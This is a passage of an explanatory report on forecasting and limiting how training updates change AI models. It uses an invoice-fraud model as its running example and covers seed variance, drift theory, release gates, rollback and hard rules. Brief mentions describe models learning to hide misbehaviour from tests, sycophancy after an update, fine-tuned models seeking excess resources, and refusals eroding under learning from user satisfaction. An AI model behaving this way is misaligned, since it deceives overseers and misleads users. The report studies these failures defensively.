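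They then had another AI model hold conversations of up to 30 turns with versions of GPT-4.1 and grade their behaviour from 1 to 10, with higher grades for more concerning behaviour. Training on the full sample raised the grade by 0.13, and training on the cleaned sample by 0.09. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it is unclear whether the cleaning helped in open conversation. The sample may have contained little to remove.

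A forecast that is correct when a model's step-by-step reasoning is off may be wrong when it is on, and vice versa. Chen and colleagues switched reasoning off in models that offer it. Kaplan fine-tuned one of the same models, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was harmful. The model's behaviour got steadily worse as that share rose with reasoning off, but with reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90 per cent of the advice was harmful.

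The evidence is also limited to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, on datasets of about 1,000 examples. The updates that made GPT-4o flatter its users and taught Composer to make invalid tool calls used reward signals. In that kind of training, the model's own outputs become part of the data, so there is no complete dataset to read beforehand. The same is true of the invoice model if its scores decide which verdicts arrive next month.

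For a small update, a trial run is often the better way to forecast the effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model in less than 45 minutes on one processor, and the invoice model is far smaller. Forecasting without a trial run is more valuable when training is expensive, when a team has hundreds of datasets to choose from, or when AI systems run their own fine-tuning experiments and nobody checks the results. Chen and colleagues add that fixing failures after training can teach a model to pass the tests that revealed them, or even to hide its misbehaviour.

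Trials on smaller models can help forecast the effect of new data, but their results don't always carry over to other models. Ye and colleagues found side effects by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72 per cent of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models tested, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The share fell to 53 per cent for the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict. When Chen and colleagues gave frontier models the results of fine-tuning weaker models on the same data, the AUROC of their forecasts rose to between 0.72 and 0.76, and most of the gain came from the first such result.

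Trial runs and forecasts both cover only the behaviours someone thought to check. Chen and colleagues suggest using the spillover score to flag a dataset as generally risky without predicting a specific failure. In their data, the score correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged. They haven't yet tested whether it would also flag datasets that cause failures outside their list of 16.

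## What limits prediction in principle?

Forecasts of how training data will change a model may improve as researchers find better signals. Even a perfect forecasting method would leave some uncertainty, for three reasons. A team doesn't know which data will arrive, chance during training affects which model comes out, and even a complete list of the model's weights doesn't show how it will behave on every input. Mathematicians have proved some limits on predicting future data and on inferring behaviour from weights, while the evidence about chance in training comes mostly from experiments.

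### Two futures that look the same today

Suppose the invoice company buys a shipping firm and starts to receive customs invoices, which its model has never seen. A thousand arrive before an inspector has checked any. They could all be legitimate or all be fraudulent. The old records and the new invoices are identical in both cases, so any training method will produce the same model. A model that flags 30 per cent of the customs invoices is wrong about 30 per cent of them if they are all legitimate and 70 per cent if they are all fraudulent. The two error rates always add up to 100 per cent, so one of them must be at least 50 per cent, whatever the algorithm and however many unlabelled invoices arrive.

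Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned this kind of argument into theorems. They cover every learning method that has labelled examples of the old data but only unlabelled examples of the new. Ben-David and colleagues considered three assumptions that might make learning possible:

- The right answer for each case stays the same, so there is only input drift.
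- The old and new inputs have similar distributions.
- Some single rule, of the kind the model can represent, is accurate on both old and new data.

Assuming pure input drift is provably not enough to guarantee accuracy on new data, even when combined with either one of the other assumptions. For any method and any number of examples, there is a case that satisfies both assumptions but in which the model has at least a 50 per cent chance of being wrong on half or more of the new data.

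A model can fail on new inputs even when they are similar to the old ones. In an invoice version of the paper's example, every old invoice has a total with an odd number of cents and is legitimate, while every new one has an even number of cents and is fraudulent. No right answer has changed, because no total occurs in both periods, and the share of invoices in any price range is almost the same. Yet a model trained on the old invoices approves every new one. Real fraud doesn't follow this pattern, but real invoices have so many fields that nearly every new one is a combination the model has never seen, so assuming that old cases keep their right answers provides little information about it.

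The other two assumptions are enough when they hold together. An earlier theorem, from 2006, gives

error on new data ≤ error on old data + d + λ

Here d measures how much the inputs differ, and λ is the lowest combined error on old and new data that any single rule can achieve. If the old error is 4 per cent, d is 5 points and λ is 3 points, the new error is at most 12 per cent. The team can estimate d from unlabelled invoices, but the guarantee also depends on an assumption about λ, which the team can't test until it has new verdicts.

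A popular remedy for input drift is to give more weight to old records that resemble the new ones. Ben-David and colleagues describe two cases that differ mainly in the right answers for the new data. Reweighting cuts the error on new data from about 100 per cent to nearly zero in one case, but raises it from nearly zero to about 100 per cent in the other.

These results describe worst cases, and Ben-David and colleagues accept that models often adapt well in practice. The proofs also assume the team has no labels for the new data. In the customs example, a single inspection would distinguish the two futures, so it would help more than any improvement to the algorithm.

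### What a team can guarantee without a forecast

Online learning theory provides a guarantee that requires no assumptions about how the data will change. The model makes a prediction, receives the right answer, adjusts and moves on to the next case. The guarantee limits its regret:

regret = the model's total loss − the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight

Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces the idea with a guessing game. In each round an opponent picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared difference. A player who always guesses the average of the numbers so far has regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T after T rounds, even if the opponent sees each guess before picking. After 10,000 rounds the bound is about 41, or 0.004 per round. The strategy works even if the future doesn't resemble the past, because round t can move the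 average by at most 1/t, so the guess is soon very close to the best choice for all the numbers up to and including the current one.

Squared differences are an unusually favourable loss. Convex losses in general have a single valley, and the standard method for them is online gradient descent, which takes one small training step after each case. The *Lecture Notes* (2019) on optimisation for machine learning show that its regret after T cases is at most 3GD√T, where G is the steepest slope the loss can have and D is the width of the range of allowed weights. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the regret per case shrinks towards zero.

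A fixed choice is a poor standard of comparison if the right answer keeps moving. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, compare the model with a sequence of choices that can change in every round. They write P for the total distance that these choices move. If the team knows T and P and picks the best step size, a bound that goes back to Martin Zinkevich in 2003 becomes

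regret ≤ G √( T (3.5D² + 2DP) )

Zhang and colleagues prove that in the worst case no algorithm can achieve a slower growth with T and P than this.

Suppose the invoice model has a single weight, its estimate of the share of a haulier's bill that inspectors will disallow. The loss is the absolute error, so G and D are both 1. The table shows the bound after 10,000 verdicts, or about two years of inspections.

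| How the best estimate moves | P | Maximum regret | Regret per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never moves | 0 | 187 | 0.019 |
| It jumps by 0.5 eight times | 4 | 339 | 0.034 |
| It moves by 0.1 after every verdict | 1,000 | 4,476 | 0.448 |

The guarantee in the last row is almost worthless, because a constant estimate of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. A regret bound is useful only if the right answer changes slowly relative to how often verdicts arrive.

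The team also won't know P in advance. Zhang and colleagues solve this with a method called Ader, which runs several copies of the model with different step sizes and gives more weight to the copies that have done well. Eight copies would be enough here, and the regret would still grow at the same rate.

A model with low regret can still make bad decisions. If even the best fixed estimate is wrong by 0.3 on average, the model may be wrong by 0.319. The bound applies only to the total, so most of the 187 units of excess error could fall on one haulier in a single month. The team also can't use the bound to predict the model's estimates next March, because those depend on verdicts that haven't arrived.

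The theory's conditions are also hard to meet. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and the invoice team never learns the right answer for most invoices. If the model influences its own data, the comparison may be misleading, because a different model would have received different invoices. Orabona adds that tests on fixed datasets can't replace a proof. The optimiser Adam, for example, turned out to fail on particular sequences of losses.

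### The same data, a different model

Even a team that knew all of next month's data couldn't be sure which model training on it would produce. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Such models can behave very differently once deployed.

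The toy invoice model shows why. It gives w₁ points for a round total and w₂ points for a new supplier. Suppose that in the training data every round total came from a new supplier, and these invoices deserved 2 points. All other invoices had neither feature and deserved none. Any two weights that add up to 2 then fit the data perfectly. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between the random starting weights never disappears. Starting weights of 0.3 and −0.1 end up as 1.2 and 0.8, while −0.4 and 0.6 end up as 0.5 and 1.5. Both models score held-out invoices perfectly. But when an established supplier sends an invoice with a round total, one model gives it 1.2 points and the other 0.5.

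With underspecification, faults vary from one copy of the model to another, whereas misleading training data alone would give every copy the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification in production-grade systems for images, medical scans, language and health records. They retrained each system with arbitrary differences, such as a new random seed, and ran stress tests, for example on particular subgroups or altered inputs. They found underspecification in every application.

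Later studies measured how much the choice of seed affects a model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Average accuracy was consistent across seeds, apart from two runs whose loss had spiked during training. But agreement between seeds on individual questions was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If chance agreement on four-option questions is 25 per cent, two models with that score would give the same answer to about 62 per cent of them. The largest of these models had only 410 million parameters, and stronger models may agree more often.

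Studies of fine-tuning are closer to what happens in a monthly update. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with new seeds and found that scores varied about twice as much as the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of 1,000 test questions. *Persuasion Index* (2026) fine-tuned a text classifier with ten seeds. On one dataset, its accuracy averaged 51 per cent (standard deviation 2 points), but the share of positive cases it caught averaged 59 per cent (standard deviation 26 points). An invoice model with that much variation might catch a third of frauds after one update and 85 per cent after the next. The classifier is an extreme case, because it was barely better than guessing.

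Safety also varies with the seed. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same data and settings gave a model a harmfulness score of either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Some effects of data are larger than the variation between seeds. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained five copies of an image generator on data with 1.2 per cent unsafe images and five on data with none. Around 22 per cent of the first group's output was unsafe, compared with around 18 per cent of the second's. The two groups were clearly separated even though the seed explained 6 per cent of the variation in unsafe output among the first group and 55 per cent among the second.

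Starting an update from the current weights removes only part of the randomness in training. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that the order of the data affects a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs about as much as the starting weights do, although neither changes its accuracy on familiar ones. Fixing the seed removes most of the rest. When *LODESTAR* (2026) repeated a training run with the same seed and data, the score changed by 0.0010, compared with a standard deviation of 0.0054 across seeds. The remaining difference came from sources such as the order in which the hardware added numbers.

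Of the three kinds of uncertainty, chance in training is the easiest to manage. The team can train several copies, measure how much they vary, and test the one it plans to release. But the invoice team wouldn't discover the gap between 1.2 and 0.5 points unless someone had thought to test a round total from an established supplier.

### Average loss is often predictable

A model's individual answers may change with the random seed, but its average loss hardly changes. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a 300-million-parameter language model had a standard deviation of 0.008 nats across seeds.

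A nat is the unit of a loss, such as cross-entropy, calculated with natural logarithms. An average loss of L nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L) for the correct token. A difference of 0.008 nats therefore changes that probability by about 0.8 per cent of its value.

Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, forecast the loss of new training runs from records of old ones. They gave TabPFN, a ready-made model for predicting values in tables, the settings, progress and losses of past runs, and used it to predict a new run's loss at later points. In one test, they used 81 past runs to forecast seven larger ones. With no data from the new run, the average error was 0.058 nats, or about 6 per cent in terms of the typical probability. With data from the first fifth of the run, the error on the rest fell to 0.025 nats, or about 2.5 per cent.

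The results varied a lot around the average, and only four of the seven forecasts improved. With the same information, XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, was about as accurate, at 0.024 nats. The regularity of loss curves probably matters more here than the choice of forecasting method.

Li and Liu also made a forecast for a run still in progress, the public training of a Marin model with 535 billion parameters. On 25 August 2026 they froze a prediction based on four smaller runs and the first 3.8 per cent of the large one. Over the next 14 measurements, the average error was 0.022 nats, compared with 0.058 for the project's own formula. All 14 measurements fell within the forecast's 90 per cent interval. But the project's formula didn't use the large run's early measurements, and without them TabPFN did worse than the formula, with an error of 0.079 nats. The last of the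 14 measurements came when the run was less than 15 per cent complete, so this tested a fairly short forecast.

All these runs used datasets the developers had already chosen. A team could forecast the loss of a monthly update in the same way if the new records resembled the old ones, but the forecast wouldn't cover the arrival of a new kind of record, such as customs invoices.

A good forecast of the average loss can also miss serious damage to one behaviour. Suppose bills from small foreign firms make up 0.1 per cent of a model's text, and its loss on them rises by 2 nats, so it gives the correct token about a seventh of the previous probability. The average loss rises by only 0.002 nats, which is less than a tenth of Li and Liu's forecast error and a quarter of the variation between seeds. Test scores are harder to forecast than loss. Li and Liu's predictions of average scores on ten benchmarks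 were 2.4 percentage points too low for models with a billion parameters, most of which scored higher than any model in the records.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Some abilities seem to appear abruptly as developers use larger models or more data, and researchers disagree about why. Advocates of "emergence" argue that a model must reach a certain size before it can learn certain skills. Sceptics argue that the jump comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model adds two 40-digit numbers and gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time. It then gets the whole answer right only 1.5 per cent of the time. Raising the accuracy per digit to 98 per cent lifts that figure to 45 per cent, so a modest improvement looks like a new ability when researchers score only whole answers.

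*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different explanation, based on chance. The researchers trained small models on addition with hundreds of random seeds and tested them on numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that hadn't. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. If 40 per cent of runs succeed at one size and 60 per cent at the next, the most common result switches from failure to success, and a researcher who trains one model per size will probably see a sudden jump.

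The same pattern appeared in a language model with half a billion parameters. Researchers made 80 copies of the model, reset the last layers of each at random, and retrained them on a mix of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5 per cent of the mix, most copies scored close to zero. At 10 per cent, some copies still scored close to zero, while others scored at least 25 per cent, the level of random guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 copies reached roughly that level or higher. The copies also formed two clusters when measured by loss, so the scoring method can't fully explain the split.

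This experiment is limited because much of what the copies learned was how to format their answers, and because resetting the last layers is only a substitute for full training. Still, if the explanation holds more widely, a designer may be able to forecast how likely a run is to gain an ability, but not whether the next run will gain it. The average score can also be misleading. If 60 per cent of runs score 80 and the rest score 0, the average is 48, a score that no run gets.

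### Does undecidability make behaviour unpredictable?

A more sweeping argument is that nobody can work out what a learned program will do, even with all its weights. It rests on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever approves a forged invoice. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has the property.

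No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever approve a forged invoice. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the proof. Suppose such an algorithm existed. Take any program A, and write a program B that first runs A and then, if A finishes, approves every invoice. B approves forged invoices if A finishes, and approves nothing if A runs forever. Checking B would therefore reveal whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checking algorithm can't exist.

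*Unpredictability of AI* (2019) cites Rice's theorem in arguing that people can't predict every step of a system more intelligent than they are. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) applies the theorem to AI agents that write code in general-purpose languages, and concludes that it makes governing such agents by analysing their programs impossible.

But the theorem only rules out an algorithm that is right about every program. Someone may still be able to work out what a particular program does. For example, a program whose only instruction is to reject every invoice will never approve one. A checker can also avoid this limit by leaving some programs undecided. A company could then run only the programs that the checker has shown to be safe, though it would also reject some safe ones.

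The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a model like the invoice scorer, which performs a fixed number of calculations on each invoice and then stops. The number of possible invoices is finite, so a computer could check them all in principle, but not in practice. An invoice with 100 yes-or-no fields has about 10³⁰ possible versions, and checking a billion of them every second would take 40 trillion years. Similarly, a team can find out what ten particular updates on known data will do by running them. Undecidability matters for questions with no time limit, such as whether an agent that writes and runs its own code will ever make a certain payment.

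Researchers disagree about how far Rice's theorem applies, even to very general machines. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used it in 2021 to argue that nobody can decide in general whether an arbitrary machine has properties such as being safely contained. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, concludes that the theorem can't in general settle such questions. Deciding them is therefore not necessarily impossible, but Fox doesn't provide a way to do it.

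Statistical forecasts don't require anyone to understand the program. If the invoice team checks the model's decisions on 3,000 randomly chosen invoices and finds no serious error, it can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious errors is below 0.1 per cent. The calculation is the same for a simple formula and for a network that nobody understands. *Unpredictability of AI* concedes that people may be able to predict a system's overall results with some statistical certainty, even if they can't predict the steps. The 0.1 per cent limit holds only for the model the team tested and for invoices from the same mix. The team needs a new sample after an update or once customs invoices start to arrive.

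## How can designers limit change they cannot predict?

A team that can't predict how an update will change a model can still limit the harm the update does. The team can control which records go into training, how much the new model may differ from the old one, and how many invoices a new version handles before anyone has checked its work. It can also enforce rules in separate software, so that no version of the model can override them.

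### Checking and logging the data

The earliest safeguard is to check the data before training starts. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes the checks on the ride-hailing company's platform, which runs more than 20,000 training jobs a month. Software looks for fields of the wrong type and for values whose distribution has shifted. Missing values must be marked as missing, because a placeholder such as zero would look like real data. Checks like these would keep a month of invoice amounts mistakenly recorded in cents out of the training set.

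A filter catches malformed records but not well-formed ones with unwanted effects, such as the lists of numbers that pass on a preference in subliminal learning. A strict filter can also discard the examples the model most needs, such as the first customs invoices, because they look abnormal.

Logging makes later repairs possible, though it doesn't prevent unwanted changes. A team that knows exactly which records went into each version can retrain without a bad batch. Each training run at Uber produces a standard report on data quality, the importance of each input and test performance. A full log takes up storage and may conflict with a duty to delete a supplier's records.

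### Restricting what an update may change

Freezing part of a model protects every case that depends only on the frozen weights, but few teams can divide their work that way. A common compromise is low-rank adaptation, which trains a small adapter that influences every output. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

A small adapter saves memory but doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. Kaplan trained adapters of the same size (rank 16) on either correct or harmful medical advice, then asked the model, among other things, whether it would take more resources or access than its task needed. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the model declined in 87.8 per cent of answers after training on correct advice and in 44.8 per cent after training on harmful advice.

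A team can limit behaviour more directly by penalising changes in the model's outputs:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + β × average of D(x)

D(x) = Σ p_old(y | x) log [ p_old(y | x) / p_θ(y | x) ]

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new data. D(x) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new models' probabilities for the possible answers y to case x, and it is zero when the probabilities match. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one. Elastic weight consolidation instead penalises changes to the weights.

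If an invoice's score falls from 0.80 to 0.78, D is about 0.001. If it falls to 0.60, D is about 0.09, so a change ten times as large makes D nearly 80 times as large. The penalty therefore allows small adjustments and discourages large ones. But it applies to the average D across invoices. If the new model reverses its judgement on one invoice in 10,000, from 0.9 to 0.1, the average rises by less than 0.0002, which is less than if every score moved from 0.80 to 0.78.

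The penalty also protects only the outputs it measures. In early runs reported in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), it covered the first token the model generated instead of the first token of its reply, and the replies collapsed. Later runs moved the penalty and used a gentler training method, and the models answered normally.

The main drawback of the penalty is slower learning. When the company raises its signature limit, the model's scores for $9,900 invoices should change sharply, but the penalty keeps them closer to their outdated values.

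### The release gate

The team can test a candidate before releasing it. Uber requires a backtest, which runs the candidate on past production data and can reveal losses that an overall average hides. *A Practical Guide to Maintaining Machine Learning in Production*, by the engineer Yan, recommends stopping the release automatically if a check fails, because a stale model is better than a misbehaving one. That is a sensible default, but it fails if the stale model is the one misbehaving, as it would be after the signature limit changes.

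Yan also suggests comparing the two models' predictions item by item. If a product jumps from 10,000th place in a ranking to first, something has probably gone wrong. Even without existing labels, the invoice team could ask an inspector to read the 50 invoices whose scores changed most.

A gate limits losses only on what it measures. OpenAI's gate had no test for sycophancy when the GPT-4o update passed. A gate also needs more labelled cases than teams may expect. In the earlier comparison of two invoice models, one model was right and the other wrong on 80 of 1,000 invoices. If a candidate is as accurate as the current model and they differ in this way at the same rate, the team needs about 5,000 labelled invoices, or just over a year of inspections, to test whether the candidate is less than 1 percentage point worse. That sample gives the team an 80 per cent chance of showing this with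 95 per cent confidence.

### Shadow tests and gradual rollout

Backtests can't reproduce everything that happens in live use. In a shadow test, a candidate model receives the same live inputs as the current model, but nobody acts on the candidate's outputs. More than 75 per cent of critical online uses at Uber include a shadow test.

Nugman (2022), in *Ship to Production, Darkly*, explains how the delivery company DoorDash limits unexpected changes when it deploys a new fraud model. The model first shadows about 1 per cent of traffic, making predictions that don't affect decisions. Engineers look for missing data sources and timeouts, and check that the live system calculates each input the same way as in training. They start small partly because a model with heavy database queries could overload the whole system. The model then shadows all the traffic. If it still looks sound, engineers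 run an experiment to compare its decisions with the old model's, and they replace the old model only if the improvement is statistically significant.

Shadowing requires computing every case twice, and it delays the release. It also can't show how people would respond to the new decisions. Suppose the candidate's top 400 invoices include 60 that the current model ranked below its own top 400. Unless the team sets aside time for inspectors to examine those 60, nobody will learn whether the candidate was right about them.

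A gradual rollout puts real decisions at risk but limits how many. If a new version wrongly delays 2 per cent of legitimate payments, it delays about 800 a month when it handles the whole workload and 80 when it handles a tenth. Rare faults can still go undetected. A fault that affects one invoice in 10,000 has about a two-thirds chance of not appearing among 4,000 invoices, though it would cause four errors a month after full release.

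Detecting a small loss in average performance also requires a large sample. For a metric that averages about 0.8, Uber calculated that it needs about 18,000 users across the new and old versions to be 90 per cent confident that a rollout hasn't caused a regression of more than 3 per cent. The invoice company has enough invoices for that, but it gets only 400 verdicts a month.

Teams can test the rollout system itself. *Canary deployment*, from the software-architecture guide arc42, recommends releasing a deliberately faulty version, such as one with a 5 per cent error rate, and checking that the system withdraws it before it moves beyond the first stage.

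### Monitoring and rollback

Uber's system automatically restores the last good version of a model if error rates, response times or processor use cross a threshold during a rollout. It also monitors the distribution of scores and the rate of missing inputs. According to Uber, problems that once lasted days are now detected within hours. Most of these signals need no labels, so they are available quickly but reveal little about missed fraud. A model can respond quickly and produce a normal spread of scores while giving low scores to fraudulent invoices.

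Rollback limits how long a fault lasts. arc42 suggests practising it, with a target such as under 60 seconds, while OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o. Detection speed usually matters more than rollback speed. If the invoice team takes ten days to notice a fault, the model will already have scored about 13,000 invoices, and a one-minute rollback can't recover payments already made. The faulty version's verdicts will also stay in the training data unless someone removes them.

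Designers have to keep the old version available and usable. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and Raibulet, in *Evolvability of Machine Learning-based Systems*, recommend storing old models to reuse when drift recurs, such as the December surge in odd invoice amounts. The memory needed is negligible for small decision trees but can be a problem for networks with millions of parameters. By contrast, Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* describes an automatic process that retires models nobody has used for a set period, which saved substantial resources. But a team that retires old versions too early may have no sound version to return to when a slowly developing fault emerges.

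Leest and colleagues also advise caution with automatic responses to drift alarms. False alarms are inevitable, and a real change may be brief, so such a response could take a good model out of service.

### Rules outside the model

A hard rule limits what any version can do, even one that has passed every test by mistake. Suppose the company lets its invoice agent pay bills. Separate software could release a payment automatically only if

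amount ≤ $10,000 and total automatic payments today ≤ $50,000

and send everything else to a person. No update can then lose more than $50,000 a day through automatic payments. The guarantee holds for online updates and growing memories too, because it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. It does require that the agent has no other way to move money and can't edit the rule.

The limit does not prevent smaller errors. A fraudster can send five invoices for $9,900 every day, and the rule will allow the full $49,500 to be paid each day if the agent approves them. The rule also makes an honest supplier with a $30,000 invoice wait for a person to review it. Some harms, such as a gradual bias against small foreign firms, are difficult to define in a rule.

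*Fighting Fraud at Scale* (Jiang and Upadhyaya, 2026) describes a large system of this kind at DoorDash. Fraud rules used to be part of the application's code, and even small changes took days. The company moved them into a separate engine, which now has thousands of active rules and handles about 10,000 requests per second at peak. The time needed for a safe policy change fell by more than 80 per cent.

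The engine records every change, and staff can reverse any of them. A rule is easier to read than a set of weights, but its effects on live traffic can be just as surprising, and one overly broad condition could affect thousands of legitimate customers within seconds. Each new rule therefore still goes through backtesting, shadowing or an experiment before it takes effect.

### How repeated gates let a model get worse

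A gate usually has to allow some loss, because measurements are noisy and an update's benefits may outweigh a small loss. Suppose the invoice team accepts any candidate that is at most 1 percentage point less accurate than the current model. Ten successive updates that each lower accuracy by 0.9 points would all pass, and together they would lower it by 9 points.

Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for the gradual decline that can occur when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the previous one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem for diagnostic software. They scored models on sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software catches, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Their approval rules let a new version lose up to 5 points on one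 measure if it improved on the other.

In the first simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In the second, models improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the sensitivity of the last approved model.

| What each new model must match | Slow decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
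|---|---|---|
| Nothing (approve every update) | not reported | 71.1% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

A gate that compared each new model with the last version failed in the slow decline. It approved about nine replacements, and sensitivity fell by 7 points. A gate that compared each new model with the original alone failed in the second simulation, where it approved about 42 replacements. Once the models had improved, a new one could be much worse than the current version and still match the weak original.

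Designers can compare each candidate with both the last version and a fixed original. If each comparison allows a loss of at most 1 point, the model can never fall more than 1 point below the original. But it can still lose later gains. Suppose accuracy has risen from 90 to 95 per cent. Six updates that each lose 0.9 points would pass both tests and bring accuracy down to 89.6 per cent. Comparing each candidate with the best version so far would block the second of those updates. The strict policies of Feng and colleagues do this by comparing each candidate with every approved version, and they also limit the expected number of bad approvals over a set period.

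The same problem affects the penalty on distance from the old model. If each monthly update can move an invoice's score by up to 0.02 from last month's, the score can move by up to 0.24 in a year. Penalizing distance from a fixed original model prevents this, but it increasingly limits legitimate change.

Strict approval policies delay good updates. When the simulated developer simply retrained on a growing dataset, approving every update gave an average sensitivity of 92.2 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent under one of the strict policies. By the end of the simulation, the sensitivities were nearly equal, at 95.8 and 95.2 per cent respectively.

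The strict policies also assume that the ranking of models stays fairly stable. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking change, a strict gate averaged 68.7 per cent sensitivity, lower than the 71.2 per cent average from never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) therefore looks for approval rules that can handle shifting data. For long periods, Feng and colleagues suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

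### Reusing one test set

Labeling new invoices is expensive, so a team will be tempted to test every update on the same ones. The developers learn a little about those invoices from each test. They may keep a change that passed only by luck, build on it, and gradually fit the model to the test set.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who proposed 50 changes to a model and tested them all on the same 100 cases. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer adjusted irrelevant weights up and down and kept going in any direction that passed. Although each test had a 10 per cent error limit, at least one worse model passed 75 per cent of the time. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUROC, a measure of ranking accuracy, had risen by at least 0.02, when it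 had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

One way to prevent this is to tell the developers only whether a candidate passed, and to make the pass mark stricter. The pass mark has to account for every path the developers might have taken, since each pass or failure can change what they try next. With 15 updates, there are 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, possible tests across all the paths. Dividing a 10 per cent error limit equally among them leaves about 0.0003 per cent for each, so only large improvements pass.

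Feng and colleagues reduce this drawback in two ways. When a candidate passes, its share of the error limit goes to later tests. Their methods also account for the similarity between successive models, because similar models tend to do well by chance on the same cases. In a second simulation with 800 test cases and 15 opportunities to update, equal sharing approved two updates on average and the best new method approved 5.5. The final AUROC was 0.75 with equal sharing and 0.80 with the new method. A drawback remains for developers, who learn that a candidate failed but not where.

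### Measuring behavioural drift

A gate for behaviour also needs a reliable measurement. Suppose the share of harmful answers rises from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent after an update. The update may have changed the model's behaviour, or the answers may have varied by chance. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

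Kaplan starts by checking the behaviour test itself with a null test, in which one model answers all the questions twice and any difference should be due to chance. On questions about self-interest, two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95 per cent intervals for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

The next step is to measure the effect of known amounts of harmful data. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of a model on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so only the harmful content could explain a steady trend. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in Qwen3.5-9B's share of acceptable answers about self-interest, compared with training on correct advice only.

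| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A gate that tested only with reasoning on would have passed the model trained on 75 per cent harmful advice, although the same model gave far worse answers with reasoning off. Measurements of the model's internal activity also changed steadily as the share of harmful advice increased, so the training had changed the model even though its reasoned answers looked fine.

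Letting the model reason for about 256 tokens removed most of the shift at 75 per cent, even though the reasoning was often cut off. The cause is uncertain. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed the model's direct answers more than its reasoned ones. Reasoning may also give the original safety training more influence. Kaplan found little sign that the model reasoned towards a bad answer and then concealed it. Testing both with and without reasoning is important because companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money.

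An overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behaviour, the average barely moved, while acceptable answers about self-interest fell by about 18 points. Internal measurements have the opposite weakness, because they react to harmless changes. Correct advice alone did not make the answers worse, but it moved the internal measurement for power-seeking about twice as far as the harmful content added afterwards did.

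With this method, a team trains two copies of the model, one with the questionable data and one without, and compares their answers to the same questions. The team should also report the smallest change its test could reliably detect. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, that was about 3 points when the model reasoned and 6.5 to 11 points in noisier cases. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. A better AI judge would help much less, since most of the noise came from the models' randomness. The experiments covered only two small open models and a few kinds of behaviour, and the method can't detect changes that the questions don't test for.

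### When evaluations expire

Safety test results apply to the version of a model that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that these results become outdated if the model keeps learning in use. In one of its examples, a coding assistant refuses a request, and the user replies that the work is legitimate security testing. That is usually true, so a model that learns from user satisfaction becomes less and less willing to refuse. The original test of its refusals then no longer applies, even though no one has attacked the model.

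The article proposes four responses, and partial versions of all of them already exist:

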